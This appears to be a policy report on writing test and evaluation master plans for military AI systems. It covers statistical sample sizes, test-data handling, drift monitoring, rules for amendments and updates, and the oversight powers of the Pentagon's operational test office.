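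When a model has to pass every threshold, extra thresholds don't help a poor model, but they give a good one more chances to fail. With three independent measures and 80 per cent power on each, a model that meets all three objectives passes all three tests 51 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires about 93 per cent power on each test. Drafters who add measures without adding footage unintentionally make the test harder to pass.

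Checking results as they accumulate raises the chance of a false pass, much as repeated testing does. Suppose testers check the results after 22, 65 and 128 clips, and stop with a pass if the model has met the pass mark for that row of the table of plans. Each pass mark gives 90 per cent confidence when used alone. But a model with a recall of exactly 0.90 passes at one of the three checks about 21 per cent of the time, so the real confidence is about 79 per cent.

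Testers can still stop early if they write the rules first and make the early pass mark stricter. For the 128-clip test, a sequential plan could be:

- Stop and fail the model at its ninth miss.
- After 65 clips, stop and pass it if it has missed at most one.
- Otherwise continue to 128 clips, and pass it if it has missed at most eight.

The plan keeps confidence at 90 per cent and power at about 81 per cent. A poor model with a recall of 0.80 reaches its ninth miss after 45 clips on average, which saves nearly two-thirds of the clips. An excellent model with a recall of 0.98 has a 63 per cent chance of passing at the halfway point. A model at the objective of 0.95 has only a 16 per cent chance, so the programme still has to budget for all 128 clips.

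Testers can also take a Bayesian approach, starting with a probability distribution that describes what they already believe about the system (the prior) and updating it as results arrive. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, used this approach to judge during a test whether a system had already met or failed its criteria with enough confidence. They applied it to data from the Stryker family of armoured vehicles to find how many miles of driving the Army could have skipped for each variant.

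Reusing earlier data can reduce the testing required, but much depends on how far testers trust that data. Freeman and colleagues compared three methods of combining developmental and operational results. The first fits a single model to all the data, and testers must refit it when more data arrive. The second gives the earlier results a fixed, reduced weight. The third estimates the weight from the data, which leaves less to the analyst's judgement but takes much more computing.

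The weight given to developmental test results can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the vehicle detector misses three of 60 clips in an operational test. Starting from a prior that treats every recall as equally likely, the probability that its true recall exceeds 0.90 is 87 per cent. If it had also found 190 of 200 vehicles in developmental testing, and testers count those results at one-tenth of their weight, the probability rises to 92 per cent. Under a decision rule that requires 90 per cent, the detector passes only when the earlier results are included. The plan should therefore fix the weight before the operational test, along with the points at which testers may stop. Testers can simulate the whole procedure beforehand to estimate how often it would pass a model that is not good enough.

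### Frames from the same video

All these sample sizes assume independent items, but video frames are rarely independent. Two frames from the same flight share a road, a camera, the weather and often a truck. If the model misses the truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for frames that always give the same result. If N frames come from videos with m frames each, the equivalent number of independent frames is:

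N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test uses 1,000 frames, 50 from each of 20 videos, and the correlation between frames from the same video is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 frames provide about as much information as 93 independent frames. If the model finds the vehicle in 93 per cent of the 1,000 frames, a tester who treats them as independent would calculate, with 90 per cent confidence, that the true recall is at least 0.92. The correct lower limit is just under 0.90, so the model has not met its threshold.

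Extracting more frames from those 20 videos barely helps, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent frames, and the plan needs 128. Five frames from each of 47 videos, 235 in total, would be enough. The plan should therefore state the number of separate flights, the number of frames, and the correlation the drafters assumed, which they can estimate from earlier footage. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the original 1,000 frames are equivalent to only about 49 independent ones.

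The same problem affects the test with soldiers. Testers need about 59 independent vehicles to distinguish a threshold of 0.80 from an objective of 0.90 for analysts' reports. But some analysts are more accurate than others, so reports from the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, four analysts can supply the equivalent of at most 40 independent vehicles, however many shifts they work.

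Limits on the order of trials can reduce a test's confidence and power further. A sample plan in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, part of an older guidebook, describes its stated confidence and power as maximums because the testers could not fully randomize the tr"order". A drone crew, for example, can't switch between noon and dusk from one clip to the next. If one crew flies all the dusk missions, the testers may not be able to tell whether the light or the crew caused a drop in recall.

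### Variation between runs

Randomness can enter the testing of an AI system at different points, and each calls for a different kind of repetition. Most current models, once trained, produce the same output whenever they are given exactly the same input, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. The variation in use comes from noisy sensors, missing data, faulty equipment and changing surroundings. Running one stored clip through such a model 100 times therefore gives the same result each time, so testers learn more from 100 different flights.

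*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of chance in training, including the order of the examples, the model's starting values and differences between software versions. The Department of Defense manual on AI requires test planners to consider that the same training data may produce different models on different runs.

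If a programme will field one trained model, testers need to test that model, and the spread between training runs matters mainly because the next version may perform differently. If the aim is to approve the training process, so that later versions need less testing, each training run counts as one trial. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 80 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of runs produce an adequate model takes 16 runs, all successful. Each of the 16 models also needs enough test footage to show that it is adequate. Few programmes could train and test that many large models, though it may be practical for a small detector that trains overnight.

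### Choosing which conditions to test

If the drafters set a separate threshold for dusk, they need another 128 vehicle clips filmed then. Two kinds of light, two kinds of cover and two altitudes make eight combinations, and testing all eight fully would take 1,024 clips.

Designed experiments reduce this cost by varying several factors at once. Suppose testers want to know whether recall falls from 0.95 by day to 0.85 at dusk. The number of clips they need at each level is about:

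n = (z_C + z_P)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. With 90 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power, the test needs about 80 clips in each light. Testers can divide the 160 clips among the eight combinations, 20 to each. Half the clips are then in trees and half in the open, and half are from high altitude and half from low, so testers can use the same 160 clips to test the other two factors. Changing one condition at a time from a common starting point would take 320 clips.

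*Power Analysis Tutorial* (2016) defines power differently, as the probability of concluding that a factor is important when it really is. A test can have 80 per cent power to detect the effect of dusk and far less power to pass a good model, so a plan that states "80 per cent power" should specify which conclusion the figure applies to. Even if the model finds every vehicle in the 20 clips for one combination, those clips alone show with 90 per cent confidence only that recall for that combination is at least 0.89.

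An even spread also changes the overall figure. The earlier model, with a recall of 0.97 by day and 0.40 at dusk, scored about 0.91 overall because most of its clips came from daylight. With equal numbers of day and dusk clips, it would score about 0.69. Both figures are correct, so the plan has to specify which one the threshold applies to and what weights the analysts will use to convert between them.

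Drafters don't always know at the start which factors matter. Sample wording in an old DOT&E guidebook lets the test strategy change after the first events, so operational testers can focus on factors that proved significant or are of particular operational interest. This is a sensible use of early results, but the plan remains a commitment only if it also states how large an effect must be before testers follow it up.

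When there are too many factors for a full experiment, testers can aim for coverage. The Department of Defense manual on AI defines combinatorial testing as an attempt to test all possible interactions of a system's inputs systematically. In practice testers usually settle for every pair of conditions, or every set of three. Four types of clip are enough to include every pair in the example:

| Type | Light | Cover | Altitude |
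|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Open | Low |
| 2 | Day | Trees | High |
| 3 | Dusk | Open | High |
| 4 | Dusk | Trees | Low |

Every pair of dusk, trees and high altitude appears in some clip, but no clip has all three together, which may be exactly where the model fails. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors, and so does the number of combinations left untested. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, but they leave out at least a quarter of the possible sets of three.

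Coverage also doesn't measure how well the model performed. One clip of a truck under trees at dusk covers that pair, but a single success on that clip is very weak evidence about recall, so a plan needs a sample size as well as a coverage target.

Drafters may not think of every relevant factor beforehand. Seif and colleagues built a system that detects and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. When they mapped the detector's errors, they found that most missed and incorrect detections were near the edges of the picture. Testers could have covered every combination of light, weather and altitude without discovering this pattern.

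The Department of Defense testing guidebook goes further and concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers can fly an aircraft at a few speeds and estimate its behaviour in between, because they know from physics where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. Most machine-learning models have no comparable theory, so a designed experiment can miss failures that lie between its test points.

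The guidebook's remedy is to search for failures deliberately. Testers or software alter the inputs step by step, using each result to choose the next alteration, until the model fails. For some models, mathematical proofs can also establish an upper limit on the model's error. The search usually needs an approved simulation, and its results don't belong in the recall figure. If testers find 30 images that defeat the model after trying 5,000 alterations, they know such failures exist, but not how often soldiers will encounter them. The plan can still specify in advance the number of attempts, the changes allowed and the kind of failure that would stop the programme.

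## What must stay fixed during testing, and what happens when the model changes

A test on 128 vehicle clips has its calculated confidence and power only if the developer has never used those clips and soldiers will receive the same model that was tested. Both conditions are hard to meet with a machine-learning model, because developers need a constant supply of footage and may retrain the model before testers finish writing up the last result. The master plan therefore has to fix the test data and the model version until the deciding test is over, and set rules for what happens if either changes later.

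### The four datasets

The Department of Defense manual on AI divides a programme's data into four sets. For the vehicle-finding model, they might look like this:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers and testers | 400 hours of labelled drone video |
| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Developers and testers | 40 more hours from the same area |
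| Test | Measure what the finished model can and can't do | Developers and testers | 40 hours that the developers set aside |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in operations | Testers only | Flights over places the developers have never filmed |

Two of the names can mislead. Engineers usually use "validation" for showing that a product meets its users' needs, but here developers use the validation data to tune the model. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of AI medical devices, uses the clearer name "tuning data". The name "test dataset" can mislead because the developers know its clips, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model will perform on unfamiliar footage. Developers and testers share this dataset so that they evaluate the model consistently. If the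 developer measures a recall of 0.93 on it and the testers get 0.88, one of them has probably made a mistake or counted the clips differently.

Testers need the independent test dataset for that. The manual tells them to base it on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and to make it representative of operations. It should mix familiar and new conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For the vehicle detector, testers might film an unfamiliar town and include footage from a camera with a dirty lens.

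Consecutive video frames from a flight are almost identical. If one is in the training data and the next is in the independent set, the model is tested on nearly the same picture it was trained on, so video needs a stricter rule than having no items in common with the other three sets. The FDA guidance is stricter, recommending that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training and tuning data. The drafters of a master plan can similarly separate the datasets by flight, and by location if soldiers will use the model in new places.

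Under the manual, the programme manager and the government's test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data. The testers and the agent identify data that nobody has used for training and withhold it for independent testing. The manual doesn't define who may serve as the agent or who should employ them. An agent whose pay depended on the programme's schedule would be a poor choice to protect the data, so the plan should name the agent and their employer, and require a log of everyone who opens the withheld files.

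The drafters should also write "independent test dataset" in full every time. In one passage of the manual, developers and testers share the test datasets, but in another, testers must withhold "the test datasets". The second passage presumably means the independent ones, but a contractor could cite the first to ask for the withheld clips.

### How test data lose their value

Developers contaminate a test set when they train a model on its items or on close copies of them. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned new arithmetic problems that matched the style and difficulty of a popular public set, then gave both sets to leading language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely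 to generate the public problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. Many of the strongest models showed little sign of contamination, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

Developers can also make a test set unreliable without training on it. Suppose they test 20 versions of the vehicle detector, each with a true recall of 0.90, on the same 200 vehicle clips. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 0.94 on average, by luck. A second run on those clips will give the same score, because most trained models produce the same output from the same input. Only new clips can expose the error. In practice the versions will tend to miss the same vehicles, which reduces the inflation. But a team that keeps every change that raises the score will gradually fit its model to those 200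 clips.

Testers can cause this themselves by reporting too much. A list of the missed clips helps engineers most, but it also reveals the most about the test. A pass or fail result alone reveals little but isn't much help to them. The FDA guidance asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning substantial information about the data and the results.

One workable rule is to move a clip into the shared test dataset once testers have discussed it with the developer, and to replace it with a new one. Replacing all 128 clips would require filming about 71 more hours of drone video, which the programme should budget for before the first test.

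Replacement also makes scores harder to compare. If recall falls from 0.93 to 0.90 after the testers add footage, the new model may be worse or the new clips may be harder. Running the old model on the new clips would distinguish these explanations, so the programme needs to keep the old model runnable.

### Recording the version under test

Under the manual, test plans must describe when, how and how often developers train each model, including any training that takes place during a test event. Testers must use data and model versioning to identify changes to the inputs and outputs of the AI components, and must distinguish real from synthetic data. For the vehicle detector, a useful version record might contain:

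- the trained model file and its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file
- the versions of the training footage and its labels
- the training settings, software versions and random starting values
- the confidence score above which the model raises an alert
- the camera, the drone's computer, and any processing of the video before it reaches the model

Testers can easily forget to keep the alert score fixed. If an engineer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4, the model will raise more alerts, so recall and false alarms can both rise without any retraining. Hardware matters too, because developers often compress a model to fit on a small computer. The manual requires evaluators to consider the effects of such compression or conversion. If testers measured the full model on a workstation, they still need to test the compressed version on the drone.

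The data cards and model cards in the master plan summarise much of this information for people outside the development team, but testers can't check the developer's work from the cards alone. If a model card reports a recall of 0.93 on unseen footage, testers need the footage itself to find out whether the training set contained the same trucks.

Testers can get this access only if the contract allows it. The AI manual calls for testers to help the programme manager write contract terms that give them access to the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, the training methods, and the developer's computing environment. The access must be detailed enough for testers to evaluate the developer's own results. The Department of Defense manual on master plans also calls for access to the contractor's test plans before testing begins, and physical access to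 its facilities. A contractor may regard much of this as a trade secret, and the government has more bargaining power before it signs the contract.

All of this assumes that the model has finished learning when the test begins, which may not be true of agents that change while in use.

### Which changes reopen testing

The AI manual makes the programme manager responsible for setting the criteria that will trigger more operational testing after fielding. It doesn't specify how large a change in sensors, data or threats has to be, so the drafters have to decide that for their own system. For the vehicle detector, they might write:

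| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | The new version may make different errors | Repeat the recall and false-alarm tests on withheld footage |
| The drone gets a new camera | The pictures differ in colour, detail or noise | Collect footage with the new camera, then repeat both tests |
| Commanders use the model to declare roads clear for convoys | Mistakes have different consequences | Set new measures and thresholds, then test with soldiers |
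| Traffic, weather or enemy camouflage changes | The incoming video no longer resembles the test data | Label a recent sample and measure recall again |

Engineers are most likely to miss a new use of the model, because the software hasn't changed. For example, commanders may start relying on the model to clear roads only because it has worked well at the outpost.

The last row describes drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or in the model's performance on it. Testers must enable its "timely detection", according to the manual, but drift is hard to detect from the model's output alone. The earlier detector, for example, flagged 46 of 50 vehicle clips and raised 199 false alarms in 28 hours of video, a total of 245 alerts. If its recall fell from 0.92 to 0.60, it would flag only 30 of the vehicles, and the total would drop to 229. Chance alone often changes the count by that much,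 so monitoring only the number of alerts would probably not reveal that the model was missing 40 per cent of vehicles.

To measure recall, people have to watch video in which the model found nothing. Suppose reviewers watch 28 hours each month, enough to find about 50 vehicle clips, and the plan requires a retest if the model missed eight or more of them. If recall fell from 0.92 to 0.80, the chance of triggering a retest in a given month would be about 81 per cent. If recall stayed at 0.92, the chance of a false trigger would be about 4 per cent in a given month, but the chance of at least one over a year would be about 41 per cent.

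The drafters can make false triggers very rare by requiring a second sample to confirm the first, but the two samples together would catch a real fall to 0.80 only about 66 per cent of the time. The choice depends on whether an unnecessary retest or an undetected fault would be worse.

Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for these checks. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation because such degradation isn't a reportable event. Similarly, a detector could lose one point of recall a month without causing any incident that soldiers trace back to it.

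The manual also calls for support for automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if a bad update caused the fault, but if enemy drivers have changed their camouflage, the earlier version is likely to miss them too.

A model can sometimes be retested without revising the master plan. The programme must update the plan and seek approval again for each later acquisition decision. Major changes also call for an update, but the manual on master plans doesn't list retraining as an example. If developers retrain a model every month, the plan's drafters should therefore specify which versions need only a repeat of the existing tests and which need a new plan.

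### Gaps in the software route

The Pentagon directs programmes that consist mainly of software to the software acquisition route, which it designed for frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the route's guidance is specific enough for AI. They followed two invented programmes through the planning phase. One used a model that combined imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other was conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. For each programme, they judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support on data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight.

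For the targeting model, the guidance was explicit only on testing and gave partial support in the other four areas. The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. The two researchers concluded that the gaps came from the particular needs of AI, and that the route could handle ordinary software.

They found useful guidance on managing a model after fielding, especially in a White House memorandum on buying AI. It supports continued monitoring, test data that the agency controls, and performance standards that new versions must meet before deployment. But none of the guidance they examined defined how to identify drift or when drift should lead to retraining or fresh authorisation. A team could therefore treat a substantial change to a model as a routine software update. They also found no clear requirement to record which data, training settings and model weights each release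 used. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from faulty code, poisoned data or a compromised model.

Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the software route. Programmes on this branch would add an annex on training and evaluation data to their data strategy. Their support plans would have to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version and reauthorisation.

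Neither programme existed and the researchers observed no real outcomes, so the study shows only what a planning team would find in the documents. One researcher made all the main coding judgements, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed.

A more serious weakness is that the study included the Pentagon's 2020 instruction on testing but not the December 2024 manuals. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* states that a newer instruction supersedes the 2020 one for operational and live-fire testing. The manual on AI, issued with the newer instruction, does require data and model versioning, a monitoring plan and criteria for further testing. The study therefore probably overstates the gaps in traceability and retest triggers. However, the manual gives no method or threshold for detecting drift either, so a programme office that read every document would still have to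 devise its own.

### Amendments and moved pass marks

An amendment is legitimate if the programme records it before the deciding test. If staff already know the score when they make the amendment, they are moving the pass mark. The date on the document doesn't always show whether they knew. For example, an amendment signed on Wednesday predates an official report released on Friday, but it is still illegitimate if the engineers who signed it watched the test live on Tuesday.

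An amendment record therefore needs to state what its proposers already knew. The following procedure would be practical for most programmes:

1. Before the deciding test, the programme manager and the testers freeze the plan, the model version and the independent test dataset.
2. Anyone who wants a change submits the old and new wording, the reason, and a list of the relevant results they have seen.
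3. The testers recalculate the sample size, pass mark, confidence and power. They also list which earlier versions of the model would pass under each rule.
4. If the threshold comes from a requirements document, the people responsible for that document decide first. The official who approved the plan then accepts or rejects the amendment.
5. If anyone involved has seen results from the withheld data, the new rule applies only to fresh data.
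6. The final report gives the result under both the original rule and the amended one.

The third step takes little effort and shows whether an amendment's only practical effect is that last month's failed version would now pass. If so, the approving official should know that before signing.

A decision maker may have good reason to field a model that missed its threshold, for example when soldiers at the outpost have nothing better. The programme can then record that the model missed the threshold, that an official accepted the risk, and why. This leaves the threshold at 0.90 for the next version. If the programme instead lowers the threshold to 0.87, later readers will think the model met its requirement.

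The test plan needs a separate rule for faulty tests, whose results should not count, such as when a camera fails halfway through or someone labels 20 clips wrongly. People look harder for such faults after a failure than after a pass. Suppose a poor model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, and the team finds grounds to cancel and repeat one failure in three but never cancels a pass. The model's chance of eventually passing rises to about 14 per cent. Testers can prevent this by checking the equipment and labels before they calculate the score.

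The FDA guidance has a similar rule for updates to medical devices. If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the agreed plan.

### Digital master plans

Amendments are easier to trace when the plan is built from structured data rather than written as one long document. *Model Based Test and Evaluation Master Plan* (Coil, Conques and colleagues, 2025) presents such a plan, which staff then map onto a conventional document for review and signature. Staff could store the recall threshold once and link it to the decision table, the test event and the footage budget. Anyone who raised the threshold could then see immediately which test needed more clips.

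The same convenience makes it easier to change the plan without anyone noticing. An official who approves a paper plan signs a fixed set of pages, whereas an engineer who corrects one number in a database could alter every table that depends on it. This is presumably why the Department of Defense manual requires changes to digital plans to be traceable.

Software teams already use version control systems, which store each change with its author, date and explanation, and let a reader compare any two versions line by line. For a master plan, the official would sign a numbered version that nobody could edit afterwards, and testers would put that number on their report. A reader could then match the result to the versions of the plan, model and dataset. The history doesn't show whether a change was sensible, and an explanation such as "updated values" gives little information about why it was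 made.

### Agreeing on updates before they exist

Even a good amendment procedure is slow for a model that changes every month. FDA addresses the same problem in medical devices with the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets FDA approve specified future changes along with the original device, so the manufacturer can release them without further authorisation.

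The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the acceptance criteria for the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends the same three parts.

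One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and agrees beforehand that its sensitivity (the medical name for recall) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that meets both criteria. If the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the agreed plan contains no method for testing it.

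The FDA guidance calls for testing each update against both the original device and the latest version. Testing only against the latest version would allow a slow decline. If each update to the vehicle detector were allowed to lose two points of recall, five updates could all pass and still lower recall from 0.92 to 0.82. Comparing an update with the latest version is still useful because it can reveal new errors. Suppose the current detector misses 16 of 200 vehicles and the update misses 14. The update looks slightly better, but nine of its misses might be vehicles that the current version finds, and soldiers may have learned to rely on the model in those situations.

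At least one manufacturer has used such a plan for a substantial update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The update had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the software correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

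Agreed plans for model changes are still far from replacing the usual practice of locking the model. *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 machine-learning devices that FDA had authorised by June 2026, and reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation.

The main limitation is that a manufacturer has to foresee the change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses European plans to adopt the same mechanism, observes that this is often impossible for innovative devices. A vague description, such as "improvements from new data", could cover unforeseen changes but would make the advance agreement nearly meaningless. The FDA guidance therefore recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change unless the provider defined the change in advance, but according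 to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

A master plan could use the same approach for routine updates. For the vehicle detector, it might allow monthly retraining on new footage as long as the architecture, camera and use stay the same. Testers would run each new version on 128 fresh vehicle clips and repeat the false-alarm test. If the new version missed more than eight vehicles or raised too many false alarms, soldiers would keep the current one. A new camera or use would require an amendment. The 71 hours of fresh footage for each update would be expensive, and a programme that couldn't afford it should probably retrain less often.

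Military programmes, unlike those that detect lung disease, also face opponents who adapt. Drivers who learn that the detector misses trucks under netting will cover more trucks with it. The drafters can't describe next year's camouflage in the plan, but they can require testers to add examples of any new camouflage to the withheld footage, and require the retrained model to meet the same recall threshold on those examples before soldiers receive it.

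## Who approves the plan and what a failed test can stop

Thresholds, sample sizes and rules for updates restrain a programme only if someone outside it can reject a weak plan or act on a bad result. For major weapons, US law gives DOT&E the power to reject the plan. But the law doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result, so a weapon can fail its operational test and still go into full production.

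### The approval route

The programme manager drafts the plan with the working group of testers, who also run a readiness review to check that it follows the rules. If the programme is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E approves the plan, and the programme office must discuss drafts with DOT&E's staff "early and often". Otherwise, the milestone decision authority approves it. In both cases, the final version is due at least 30 calendar days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on a different timetable. Under the Department of Defense manual on master plans, nobody may begin operational testing until the approver has accepted the plan and its projected funding.

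For some of the largest programmes, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve the developmental part of the plan. For other programmes under developmental oversight, the Under Secretary only advises the milestone decision authority.

DOT&E doesn't run the programmes it reviews, but a milestone decision authority approves the test and later decides whether the system advances. An official in a hurry to field the vehicle-finding model could accept a plan with no threshold for performance at dusk, then approve the model because it met every threshold in the plan. AI companies that approve their own safety tests have a similar conflict of interest.

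### What the statutes require

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars operational testing of a major defence acquisition programme until DOT&E has approved, in writing, the adequacy of the operational test plans and their funding. After the test, the director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who may attach comments but can't edit it.

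The Pentagon can't take a major weapon beyond low-rate initial production until testers have finished the initial operational test and Congress has the report. CustomsMobile's copy of section 4171, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, still contained this ban when the site last checked it on 12 November 2026. Low-rate production normally means the smallest quantity that will supply units for the test, establish a production base and allow output to rise later, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4231*.

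Other parts of the section limit the manufacturer's influence over testing. DOT&E decides how many units of a major system the Pentagon buys for operational testing, and the service's operational test agency decides for smaller systems. A contractor's employees can't take part in the operational test of a major system, except in jobs they would also do when troops use it in combat. A contractor that helped develop a system also can't help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. This matters for AI because a developer knows which footage its model handles well.

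The section also excludes assessments based only on computer models, simulations or programme documents. If the vehicle detector were part of a major weapon, its developer couldn't satisfy the law by testing the detector only in a simulated town. Section 4172 of the U.S. Code adds survivability and lethality tests for major systems and munitions.

Section 4171 mentions the master plan by name only once, where it requires DOT&E's annual report to compare each programme's testing with its approved plan. That requirement may have lapsed, since an editorial note points to a separate law that ended the reporting duty in 2021. The law clearly protects the director's approval of the operational test plans, whatever document contains them.

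### What a poor result blocks

The consequences depend on the size of the programme:

| Situation | Major weapon programme | Smaller programme |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has approved the plan | Law forbids operational testing | Manual forbids operational testing |
| The operational test is unfinished | Law forbids full-rate production | Section 4171 doesn't forbid production |
| The system misses its thresholds | DOT&E reports its verdict, and production may proceed once Congress has the report | Section 4171 requires no report |
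| The Pentagon fields the system early | DOT&E must report as soon as practicable | Section 4171 requires no report |

The law therefore requires that the test be completed and the report delivered, but not that the system pass. The P-8A patrol aircraft, which DOT&E had judged ineffective for wide-area submarine searches, was still receiving upgrades in fiscal year 2018. The rule on early fielding is even weaker because it only speeds up the report, and Congress may still learn of a weapon's faults after troops have started using it.

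One reason to leave the final choice open is that the officials who decide on fielding also have to consider cost, urgency and what troops have now. Section 4171 doesn't make the criteria in the master plan's decision table legally binding.

DOT&E's strongest power comes before the test. A major programme can't begin its operational test without the director's approval, and it can't reach full production without the test. A director who thinks a plan has too few dusk flights can refuse to sign until the programme adds them. After the test, the director can only write a report and hope that Congress or the Secretary acts on it.

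The legal stop also suits hardware better than software. A factory needs time to go from ten aircraft to a hundred, so officials have a natural point to pause. Once one outpost has the vehicle-finding model, an engineer could copy it to dozens of others in an afternoon. The model may already be fully deployed before anyone asks for a full-rate production decision.

### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of DOT&E. In a Department of Defense memo entitled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said that redundant and non-statutory functions were hindering the rapid delivery of good systems to troops. He limited the office to 46 people: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It previously had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs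 reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

Later figures suggest a deeper cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025, rising to 45 the following January.

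The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. The extra posts would lower it to just under four if the list stayed the same length. Some of these posts are administrative, so each reviewer's load is higher than these ratios.

The reviewers, known as action officers, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Scanlon reports that DOT&E closed two directorates, including one for networked, space and missile defence systems. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted reviewers' access to test data for about two months. The reviewers, who had lost colleagues, warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but this was a risk and not a confirmed case. GAO also found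 that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

The cuts didn't change the statute, so the smaller office still has to approve the operational test plans of every major programme. If its reviewers fall behind, programmes will wait, and testing will look like the obstacle Hegseth described. The reviewers could keep up by reading each plan less carefully, but then their approval would be worth less.

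Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year in his memorandum. Members of the armed services committees asked who had calculated that figure in their August 2026 protest letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They wrote that, as of May, the Pentagon had not justified the reorganisation. They also cited section 904 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. They argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

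The services can also avoid scrutiny by choosing a different acquisition route. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the rapid prototyping and fielding route to escape some operational and live-fire tests. According to the letter, DOT&E's list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route in February 2026. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee efforts on that route.

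### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, treats military AI as a race. It ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment".

One passage calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counted testing rules among the obstacles. But a blocker to testing could also be a shortage of footage or test ranges, and removing it would allow more testing. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

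The strategy instructs the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. The same Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategies of some of the largest programmes, and is therefore responsible both for judging whether those strategies are adequate and for removing rules that slow programmes down.

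Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in users' hands within 30 days of public release, and has made this a primary criterion for buying them. Under the manual, a programme normally has to submit its test plan 30 days before the decision the plan supports. If each new model needed its own plan and fielding decision, staff would have to submit the plan on the day the model came out, then get it approved and finish the operational test within the month. They could realistically do this only if they agreed on the plan before the release, much as medical device makers do with planned updates. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI also excludes generative models, so it has no procedure for many of the models the target covers.

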